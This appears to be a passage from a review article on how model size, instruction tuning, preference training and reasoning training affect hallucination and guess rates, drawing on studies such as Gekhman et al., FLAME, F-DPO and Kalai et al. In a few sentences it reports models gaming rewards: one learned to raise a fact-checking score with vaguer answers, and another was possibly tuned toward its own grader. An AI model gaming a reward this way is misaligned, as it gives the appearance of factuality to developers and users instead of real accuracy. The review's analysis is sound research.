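| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 94% | 43% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | undisclosed | 36% | 47% | 19% |

Opus 4.8 guessed more often than GLM-5.2 when it lacked the answer, but it gave slightly fewer wrong answers overall and almost twice as many correct ones. GLM-5.2's accuracy is surprisingly low, 12 points below that of the much smaller V4 Flash. It may simply know less, but it also did not attempt, or only partly answered, about 54% of the questions, and it could probably have got some of those right if it had guessed more often.

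Another commenter on the thread raised a problem with comparing guess rates. A model's guess rate is calculated only on the questions it fails to answer correctly, and models with different knowledge fail on different questions. If a larger model fails only on the hardest questions, those may be the ones where a false answer is hardest to recognize. A smaller, less knowledgeable model also fails on many easier questions, where it may be more obvious that it doesn't know the answer. The larger model could then have a higher guess rate even if it declined at least as often as the smaller one on every question that both failed to answer correctly. The bias could also run the other way if very obscure subjects are easier to recognize as unknown. Comparing the two models only on questions that neither can answer would largely solve this problem, but it requires the individual replies as well as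 the published scores.

### From avoidance to wrong answers in older models

The idea that larger models guess more predates this dispute. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience research collaboration. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about the location and size of cities, multiple-choice science questions, and transformations of supplied information, such as alphabetizing a list of drugs. The team worded each task in 15 ways and classified each reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

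Avoidance fell sharply from the smallest GPT-3 model to the tuned text-davinci-003, and wrong answers increasingly replaced it. Avoidance rose slightly with GPT-3.5 Turbo, then almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA models showed the same trend more weakly. Avoidance also rarely increased as questions got harder, so users could not count on a model to decline the hardest ones.

These comparisons mix size with tuning, because the later GPT models had also gone through instruction tuning and preference training. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues plotted results for LLaMA, BLOOM and the untuned GPT models against the computation used in training, with separate trends for base and tuned models. They measured incorrect answers as a share of incorrect and avoidant answers combined, which is the guess rate because they had no category for partly correct replies. This rate rose with scale.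 Among base models, the share of all questions answered incorrectly also rose considerably, even as accuracy improved.

The result for base models is weaker evidence about guessing than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues counted any non-answer, including irrelevant text, as avoidance. A small base model that responds to an anagram with more anagrams would therefore look cautious, although it never indicated that it could not solve the anagram. A larger base model is more likely to interpret the prompt as a request for an answer, and any wrong answer it gives raises its guess rate. The tuned models in this analysis are more relevant, but there were only nine, three from LLaMA and six from BLOOM.

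Most of the tasks also test skills more than recall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), a collection of researchers' reactions to the paper, Andreas Kaltenbrunner doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or additions. Pablo Haya Coll pointed out that the journal had received the paper in June 2023, so its models were out of date on publication. Haya tried some of its example prompts on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, and found that it did markedly better on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues posted dozens of examples, which they called anecdotal, of o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B making the kinds of errors the paper had described. These show that the errors still occurred, but not how often or whether model size affected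 them.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the trend reflected developers' aims, since tuning had usually penalized replies that hedged or sounded uncertain. The low guess rates of the Gemini 4 models support this view by showing that developers can greatly reduce guessing even in some of the most accurate models.

### Requests for things that do not exist

Another way to study guessing is to make requests that nobody could fulfil. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 270 such programming requests to 17 open-weight models with between 6.7 and 671 billion parameters. Some requests were mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an unlimited stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible package, header file or language feature that does not exist. Sixteen of the 17 models complied with a request to use an invented JavaScript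 package called "dotenv-vault-lite". DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip.

A reply counted as an error if it contained code or claims not based on anything real. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138 replies. The table gives the error rates by model size. The last column is the subset of the previous column that covers only JavaScript and Rust packages.

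| Size | Models | All requests | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent names | JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 4 | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 8 | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above | 5 | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models tended to have lower error rates on theoretical impossibilities (rank correlation −0.71, p = 0.002). The correlation was weaker on nonexistent names (−0.47, p = 0.059) and just missed the usual threshold for significance. With only 17 models, a moderate effect can easily miss that threshold, so this result does not show that size makes no difference.

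The two kinds of request require different knowledge. A model can learn from textbooks that a fixed amount of memory is not enough for an exact count, and larger models retain more of what textbooks contain. No text states that "dotenv-vault-lite" does not exist, so to reject the name, a model has to detect that it has no information about the package and treat this as evidence that the package is not real. Performance improved less with size on this second task, which is much closer to recognizing that one lacks a fact.

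The size groups also differ in release date and numerical precision. All four small models date from 2023 or 2024, and all five large ones from 2025 or 2026. Dasu and colleagues ran models of up to 32 billion parameters with their weights compressed to 4 bits, and larger ones at full precision. Among the five models between 30 and 32 billion parameters, error rates ranged from 29% for Gemma 4 to 68% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a spread as wide as the gap between the smallest and largest size groups.

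The effect of size varies between pairs of models from the same developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which share a training recipe, both had an error rate of 46%. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and no better on nonexistent names (80% against 79%). But Qwen2.5-Coder's error rate fell from 69% at 7B to 37% at 32B, and these two models came out in the same year and ran at the same precision. Both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts with few active parameters (3.6 and 5.1 billion), which might explain why their error rates are so similar. Qwen3-Coder-Next is evidence against this explanation, since it has only 3 billion active parameters and an error rate of 27%.

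In 19% of the errors, the model warned that the request might be impossible but wrote the code anyway. Such warnings accompanied 4% of the errors from CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, compared with 29% for the three models with the lowest error rates. These percentages are rough because the grader agreed with people on this kind of label only 67% of the time. The wording of the request also affected the error rate, which was 64% when the code was for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. This difference was larger than the one between the middle and largest size groups.

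### Errors that accumulate in long answers

In a long answer, a model makes many claims, and an early false one may lead to others. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that this effect is worse in larger models. The main evidence comes from six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with further checks on two OLMo and three Llama models. The models wrote biographies and answered open-ended questions from LongFact++. Claude, with access to web search, split each answer into claims and judged whether the evidence supported them.

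Chakrabarti then estimated the error rate at the start of an answer, $e_0$, and at the end, $e_1$, and reported the relative rise:

$$\frac{e_1 - e_0}{e_0}$$

The relative rise in errors is hard to compare across model sizes because larger models make fewer errors at the start, so the same rise in percentage points is a larger relative rise for them. The smallest models start with so many errors that they have little room to get worse. The table therefore also gives the rise in percentage points. The biography figures come from a straight-line fit in the appendix. The LongFact++ figures describe a typical answer under the paper's main statistical model, and their rises in points are the starting error multiplied by the relative rise.

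| Qwen3 model | Biographies: error at start | Rise in points | Relative rise | LongFact++: error at start | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 90% | 3 | 3% | 63% | 9 | 14% |
| 1.7B | 83% | 7 | 9% | 38% | 19 | 49% |
| 4B | 57% | 24 | 43% | 27% | 23 | 87% |
| 8B | 41% | 18 | 44% | 21% | 20 | 97% |
| 14B | 22% | 15 | 70% | 19% | 15 | 82% |
| 32B | 20% | 22 | 110% | 11% | 17 | 153% |

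The rise in error rate over the course of an answer, measured in percentage points, stops growing at 4B on both tests. On LongFact++, the 32B model's error rate reaches about 28% by the end of an answer, which is roughly the 4B model's rate at the start. The paper's headline figure, a 39-fold growth in the relative rise on biographies between 1.7B and 32B, comes from its main statistical model. The same statistical model gives a rise of 5 points at 1.7B, 26 at 4B and 32 at 32B, so most of the growth in points happens between 1.7B and 4B.

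In the other two families, the rise doesn't grow steadily with model size either. On biographies, it was 24 points for the 1B Llama model, 19 for the 3B and 18 for the 8B, and it fell from 28 points for the smaller OLMo model to 7 for the larger one. On LongFact++, it grew from 13 to 19 points for OLMo, and went from 13 to 21 to 20 for Llama. A third test, on 48 subjects that people had raised with chatbots, gives Chakrabarti's claim its best support in absolute terms. The largest Qwen3 and Llama models had the biggest rises in their families there, 40 and 42 points, although the rise for Qwen3 14B was only 17.

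The paper also reports that one false claim makes the next more likely, and that this effect grows with model size. To limit the influence of topics that a model knew nothing about, Chakrabarti looked at answers with both true and false claims. For Qwen3 0.6B, a claim was false 80% of the time after a false claim and 74% of the time after a true one, a ratio of 1.08. For the 8B model, the figures were 50% and 29%, a ratio of 1.71. The difference was 6 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 or 21 for the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models, so it stopped growing even earlier than the other measure.

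False claims may also cluster simply because biographies often begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones, and because neighboring claims tend to concern the same detail. Chakrabarti tried to test for a causal effect by changing how the models selected words. Whenever a model's word probabilities differed sharply from those of a larger model in its family, the method reduced the probability of words for which the difference was unusual, while keeping the average difference the same. The best settings cut later false claims by 35% to 74%. This shows that word selection affects the number of errors, but the method uses a larger model at every step, so some of the improvement may come from information in that model.

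Results for long answers to scientific questions are also mixed. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, had models write a paragraph on each of 2,500 scientific concepts and then list references. In six of seven pairs of models from the same family, the larger model was better at citing real papers. The larger model's paragraphs had a higher share of supported claims in some pairs and a lower share in others.

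Chakrabarti's appendix gives more direct evidence on declining. It reports the share of biographies that contained no factual claims, which the paper treats as abstentions. Out of 64 biographies, the three smallest Qwen3 models abstained on 2, 0 and 1, while the 8B, 14B and 32B models abstained on 8, 9 and 7. The larger models declined more often even though they knew more. In HALoGEN, Llama 2 70B also declined many more biographies than the two smaller Llama 2 models. This pattern does not hold in every family, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash both answered almost everything.

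## How instruction tuning and preference training change error rates

Tuning is the most likely reason Google's Gemini models came to guess much less, but researchers cannot tell from the finished products which part of the tuning was responsible. Better evidence comes from experiments on smaller models, in which researchers changed one part of the training data or the reward and measured the result. Most of these experiments suggest that tuning adds little knowledge but strongly affects whether a model answers when it lacks the fact.

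### The errors that pretraining leaves behind

Some false statements are hard to avoid even before tuning starts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower limit on how often a base model makes them. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

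The proof links writing true statements to the task of sorting true statements from false ones. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones, and assume that the training text contains no false statements. In the sorting test, half the items come from the training text and half are random picks from $E$. A base model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. The model's own rate of false statements then satisfies

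$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of items it sorts wrongly. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the training text that the model accepts and the share of its own output that it accepts.

Both kinds of sorting mistake lead to false output. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$ and will sometimes write it. If a calibrated model rejects many valid statements from the training text, it must write rejected statements about as often as they appear in that text. The valid statements among them have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, because each has a probability of $1/|E|$ or less, so the rest of the rejected statements it writes must be false. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, since a model with a large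 $\delta$ could predict the training text better by rescaling its probabilities.

Correct birthdays are hard to tell from incorrect ones because birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one. Kalai and colleagues count singletons, facts that appear exactly once in the training data, to estimate how often a model will face a birthday it has never seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of singletons in a sample to estimate how much of the next sample will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are singletons, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, though not necessarily the singletons themselves.

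The exact bound also subtracts $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. This term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the bound is informative only for large training sets. The bound holds for any training method and model size. Size still matters in practice because small models also make errors on facts that appeared in their training data.

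*Innovation* (2026) points out a weakness in the 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that this work grew from. In that framework, a fact is anything the source documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" if it writes a true statement that is missing from Wikipedia. The 2025 version avoids this because $V$ can include true statements outside the training text. It still assumes that arbitrary facts have no pattern, although many real ones are partly guessable. On the other hand, real training text contains falsehoods, which should raise the error rate above the bound.

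The proof also covers only calibrated models. As Kalai and colleagues note, a program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors. Tuning can make a model less calibrated. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Errors that are unavoidable in a base model can therefore be avoided in a tuned one if the tuning trains it to decline to answer.

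### Instruction tuning with unfamiliar facts

Instruction tuning can also train a model to make claims it has no basis for, if the example answers contain facts that the base model never learned. Several researchers suspected that this encourages fabrication. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

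The researchers first tested which questions the model could already answer. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set collected the most probable answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as happened for 36% of the questions. They then tuned models on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions about the same 12 kinds of fact.

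The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples beforehand made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, the model had memorized all the examples, and the unknown ones lowered its accuracy. With a tuning set made up entirely of unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best point to 25.8%. On questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, it fell from 96% to 56%.

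Across all the tuning sets and stages of training, a simple formula predicted accuracy well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the tuning set made up of known and unknown examples, respectively, that the model has learned. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, on seven kinds of fact that were absent from the tuning data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming founders. The model had probably learned a general tendency to give answers that its knowledge did not support, since false beliefs about places would not explain errors about founders.

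Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The table below gives their results, converted to shares of all test questions, for a tuning set with half known and half unknown facts.

| Answers to unknown questions in tuning | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Stopped early | 43% | 57% | 0% | 100% |
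| True answer | 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% | 100% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36% | 22% | 41% | 35% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% | 32% |

With early stopping, the new labels lowered accuracy by about 7 points and the rate of wrong answers by about 35 points. The base model and the questions were the same in both cases, so this is a rare direct demonstration that tuning can change how often a model guesses far more than it changes what the model can recall.

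It is harder to tell whether tuning on unknown facts does the same damage to commercial models. The team tuned only one model, only on short questions, and the worst results came after 50 passes over the data. Zephyr's supervised stage made a single pass over its dialogues. Meta seems to have taken the risk seriously anyway. According to Gekhman and colleagues, it kept the tuning examples for its Llama 3 models in line with what the models had learned in pretraining.

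Later work has looked for the mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that, after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to produce the words of the new answers even in unrelated contexts. The paper also criticizes earlier studies, including Gekhman and colleagues', for mixing different types of knowledge in training, making it hard to tell which type causes the harm.

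### What a model says when it does not know

A tuned model still has to produce something when it meets a question outside its knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that it falls back on whatever reply worked best, on average, for the unfamiliar examples in its tuning data. During tuning, the model cannot connect those questions to their particular answers. It can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of answer they tend to have:

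$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. The fallback $P_{\text{unf}}$ is a distribution over replies that is the same for every question.

To test this, they tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. They tuned a second model on the same set, except that half the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and half C. On familiar test questions, both models favored the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

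In an experiment with open-ended trivia questions, a model tuned on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar to it. When the tuning set instead had "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly declined to answer as familiarity fell. A third tuning set had just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were not linked to familiarity, and the model trained on it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. Refusals in a tuning set must therefore be paired with questions that the particular model cannot answer. A developer who reuses a tuning set made for another model may get this pairing wrong even if every answer in the set is true.

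Reinforcement learning had the same effect through the reward. In one version, a correct answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer and an abstention both cost 3. The model then guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining cost nothing, it increasingly abstained. The second reward makes a guess worthwhile only if

$$2p - 3(1-p) > 0$$

which means that the probability $p$ of being right must exceed 60%. Both models had the same pretraining and size, and the only change was the cost of saying "I don't know".

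Kang and colleagues tested one small model and always drew the test questions from the same source as the tuning data. Commercial models are tuned on thousands of kinds of request, so their fallback response to unfamiliar questions may vary from one kind to another. That could be one reason the models in HALoGEN rejected one sort of false premise and accepted another.

### How preference training rewards longer answers

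In preference training, a rater who doesn't check the facts may prefer the more detailed of two replies. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Australia. A rater may prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the single word "Canberra", and training on that pair makes the false answer more probable.

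More detailed replies can contain more errors even when no rater prefers a false reply to a true one. A model asked for a longer biography has to include facts it is less likely to get right. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured this effect at each stage of tuning Llama 2 70B. They tuned the base model on 3,200 instructions with human answers, then used DPO with preferences that the tuned model had generated. An automatic grader checked each version's biographies of 183 people.

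| Version of Llama 2 70B | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five worked examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| After supervised tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| After supervised tuning and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| After both stages of FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |
| Meta's own Llama 2 Chat | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2 |

Between the base model and the DPO version, the number of true facts about these people rose by 9.3, so standard tuning did not erase the model's knowledge of them. The number of false statements rose by 21.5, which means only about 30% of the additional statements were true. Part of the drop in FActScore may come from the worked examples given to the base model, which probably kept its biographies short. Comparing the versions before and after DPO avoids this problem because neither was given examples. DPO made the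 biographies 22% longer and added 3.5 true facts and 8.2 false ones.

DPO also made the model more useful by the usual measure, as an automatic judge preferred the DPO version to the supervised one 73% of the time on general instructions. DPO did not lower factual precision everywhere, since the share of supported claims rose from 38.6% to 41.6% on a set of fact-based requests from the same general test.

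A smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B separated the effect of using accurate training examples from the effect of using familiar ones. Lin and colleagues let the base model look up documents, which raised its FActScore on biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained the model on these biographies and tested it without lookup, and its score fell to 35.7. Training on the model's own, less accurate biographies gave 37.9. The difference was much larger with DPO. The score dropped to 23.5 when the lookup biographies were the preferred replies and the model's own were the rejected ones. It rose to 41.6 when both replies came from the model and a fact-checking program chose the better one.

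Most likely, the lookup biographies contained details that the model did not know, so it learned to write at that level of detail without having the facts. Gekhman and colleagues had tested this explanation on short questions. It matters for any developer who tunes a small model on the output of a larger one, as the Zephyr and OpenHermes teams did.

Lin and colleagues' remedy, FLAME, uses the base model's own answers instead of human ones as supervised examples for instructions that call for facts. In the DPO stage, it adds pairs in which the preferred reply has a higher share of supported facts. Compared with the model given standard tuning, the resulting model made 6.5 fewer false statements and slightly more true ones per biography, and it followed instructions about as well. It still made more than twice as many false statements as the base model with worked examples.

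### Adding truth labels to preference pairs

F-DPO, which Chaduvula and colleagues published in January 2026, changes the preference data more directly. GPT-4o-mini labels each reply as factual ($h = 0$) or hallucinated ($h = 1$). If the preferred reply is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them, a step called label flipping. After flipping, the difference between the two labels, $\Delta h$, is 1 when only the rejected reply is hallucinated and 0 when both replies have the same label.

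The second change is a factuality margin $\lambda$ in the DPO formula. Let $m$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Standard DPO maximizes the average of $\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and F-DPO maximizes the average of

$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

For a pair with one true and one false reply, the model has to separate the two by an additional $\lambda$ to reach the same loss. With $\lambda = 100$, the setting used for the main results, these pairs keep a strong influence throughout training. Pairs in which both replies are true, or both false, work as in standard DPO.

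The team trained seven instruction-tuned open-weight models on 45,000 pairs, some with false replies that a language model had written for the purpose. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' replies to held-out prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, and the table shows the share that scored below 5.

| Starting model | Before | After standard DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
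| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO lowered it in all but Gemma 2 2B. For Qwen2.5 14B, the rate was 8.0% after DPO, 3.6% with label flipping alone, 3.2% with the margin alone, and 0.8% with both.

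These gains may be much smaller in ordinary use. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general instructions, most rates were already below 5%, and F-DPO reduced them in only four of the seven models. The grader is also the model that labeled the training data, so F-DPO could have taught the models to produce answers that it scores highly. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between the grader's scores and human ratings on a sample, but their printed examples show that the scores do not reflect truth alone. When a prompt asked how to break into an encrypted system, the grader gave a refusal a factuality score of 9 and a reply that agreed to explain a score of 1, on the grounds that doing so was illegal and unethical.

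This objection applies less to the TruthfulQA results because the questions have fixed answers. Qwen2.5 14B chose the single true answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. The results for both tests omit how often the models declined to answer, so the effect on guess rate is unknown.

### Scoring that treats a refusal as a wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have not removed guessing because most tests score only accuracy, which favors guessing over declining to answer. A developer who uses such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

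"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests, including MMLU-Pro, the coding test SWE-bench and the very hard exam HLE. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies on a 10-point scale, and the paper suggests that it too would probably score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing errors.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's article about the same research, illustrates the problem with SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

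| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |

o4-mini's accuracy was only 2 percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's, although it attempted 51 percentage points more of the questions and gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If the two models have about the same factual knowledge, then guesses on the questions gpt-5-thinking-mini declined would almost never have been correct.

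Kalai and colleagues propose that each test should announce a confidence threshold $t$ in its instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of an answer with probability $p$ of being correct is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of one point, and 90% to a penalty of nine. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of two, but its formula gives three.) AA-Omniscience already deducts one point, but its prompt mentions no threshold. With a stated threshold, testers could also check whether a model declines more often as the penalty rises.

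The argument about incentives has weaker support than the one about pretraining. Kalai and colleagues counted tests that reward guessing, but they did not train models under different scoring rules or study how developers choose between versions. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kang and colleagues tested part of this by changing the reward for abstaining, which was enough to switch a small model from guessing to declining to answer. Their experiment does not show that public leaderboards have this effect on commercial models.

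It is still unclear whether rewarding guesses in mathematics or programming affects how a model answers questions about birthdays. Gekhman and colleagues found that a habit of answering unknown questions spread from one kind of fact to another, but they tested this only on short factual questions.

A further difficulty is that guess rates have fallen a great deal in some models, including the two OpenAI models above and the Gemini 4 models, while accuracy-based tests remained common. Kalai and colleagues could reply that they describe a pressure on developers, which a company can resist if it accepts somewhat lower scores. But then, because all companies face the same public tests, the scoring of those tests cannot explain why one company's models guess more than another's. The explanation has to include what each company chose to reward.

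OpenAI also argues that a model does not have to be large to recognize when it lacks an answer. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, while one with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. This fits the finding that guess rate does not consistently rise or fall with model size, although a model needs some training to decline when it is uncertain.

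### Training models to reason

Since late 2024, many developers have added a training stage that teaches models to write out long reasoning before they answer. The usual method is reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the final answer. Another method, distillation, takes less compute and fine-tunes a model on reasoning text from a stronger one. Neither method trains the model directly on facts about people or places.

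In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with the models they came from, or the closest ones available. The table shows the accuracy of both models in six of the twelve pairs.

| Training | Models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
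| Supervised examples, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-32B base and GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5 32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation only | Llama 3.1 8B and its R1 distillation | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Distillation only | Llama 3.3 70B and its R1 distillation | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

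Yao and colleagues found that models trained with both supervised examples and reinforcement learning improved on both tests in all four pairs examined. With only one of the two stages, average accuracy fell in all eight pairs. The researchers traced some of the failures to models that repeated the same flawed reasoning or gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning. MiMo's 30-point drop on TriviaQA may therefore overstate how much factual knowledge it lost.

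The comparison reports accuracy, so a fall could come from more wrong answers or more refusals, and only more wrong answers would mean a rise in factual error. Several of the pairs also differ in more than the reasoning stage. For Qwen3-32B, for example, the comparison uses one model with reasoning switched on and off, which measures the effect of reasoning during the test, not of the training.

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, even for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In all six of their pairs, the reasoning model made more errors on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA. Four of the pairs were distillations, for which Yao and colleagues also found a decline, so the two studies disagree about models trained with reinforcement learning.

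Differences between the tests could explain the mixed results. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test whether a model can recall a fact, and writing out related facts may help it do so. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and the HaluEval task is to choose between two given answers. When a model already leans towards the right choice, long reasoning helps less and gives it more chances to go wrong. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and found that most of R1's errors came from a false step in its reasoning.

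Li and Ng blame a reward that depends only on the final answer. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, every attempt earns zero, so training gets no signal about how to change the model. Abstaining also earns zero, as it does in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize. Li and Ng's method adds a reward for each reasoning step that a supplied text supports, and it reduced errors in their tests on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models.

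*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), from researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, found that reasoning models fabricate substantially more in long answers than non-reasoning models do. The researchers tried using an automatic fact-checking score as the reward, but the model learned to raise its score by giving less detailed or less relevant answers. A reward that combined precision, detail and relevance worked better, lowering the share of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests while making answers 23% more detailed.

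The effect of reasoning training thus depends on what it rewards and on whether the test requires recall. There is little evidence from 2026. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), which deals with small models and faithfulness to a supplied text, still describes the errors of reasoning models as largely unexplored.

### Models tuned on scientific text

In June 2026, Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested whether tuning a model on scientific text helps it get scientific facts right. They compared seven science-tuned models with the general models they came from, using the same paragraphs on scientific concepts and lists of references as in their comparison of model sizes.

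The science-tuned model scored lower on references in all seven pairs. With Qwen3 32B, for example, the score fell from 0.37 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the score combines the share of references that exist with the number of real ones, up to a target of five, so a model that lists fewer references can lose points without inventing more. The 70B SciTulu listed an average of 2.1 references per concept, compared with 5.1 for its general counterpart, so some of the decline in this pair probably comes from listing fewer references.

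The evidence on the paragraphs is mixed. When the grader checked claims against a survey article on the concept, the science-tuned model did worse in six pairs, though in one by only 0.001. When it checked claims against web search results, for only three pairs, one science-tuned model did better than its counterpart. All the overall differences are small. The graders also agreed poorly with human judges on scientific claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for the web-based check and 0.05 for the survey-based one.

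Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that scientific tuning makes models sound more certain but lowers their internal certainty, measured by the probabilities they assign to their own words. Their figures support the conclusion about internal certainty only for smaller models. The probabilities fell in all four pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in all three larger pairs. The wording became more certain in five of the seven pairs, by at most 0.06 on a six-point scale.

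SciTulu was instruction-tuned on scientific tasks, while SciLitLLM was first pretrained further on billions of tokens of textbooks and papers. The study cannot show which method caused which change, but it casts doubt on whether a scientific label is a reason to trust a model's references.

### What an "instruct" or "chat" model combines

Differences in error rates between "instruct" or "chat" models from two families reflect each developer's choices about tuning as well as pretraining and size. Pretraining and size largely determine which facts a model has. Tuning determines how long its answers are and whether it declines to answer when it lacks a fact, and can also make stored facts harder or easier to recall. A released model may have gone through supervised tuning, preference training and reasoning training, and the developer may not have published the data for any of them.

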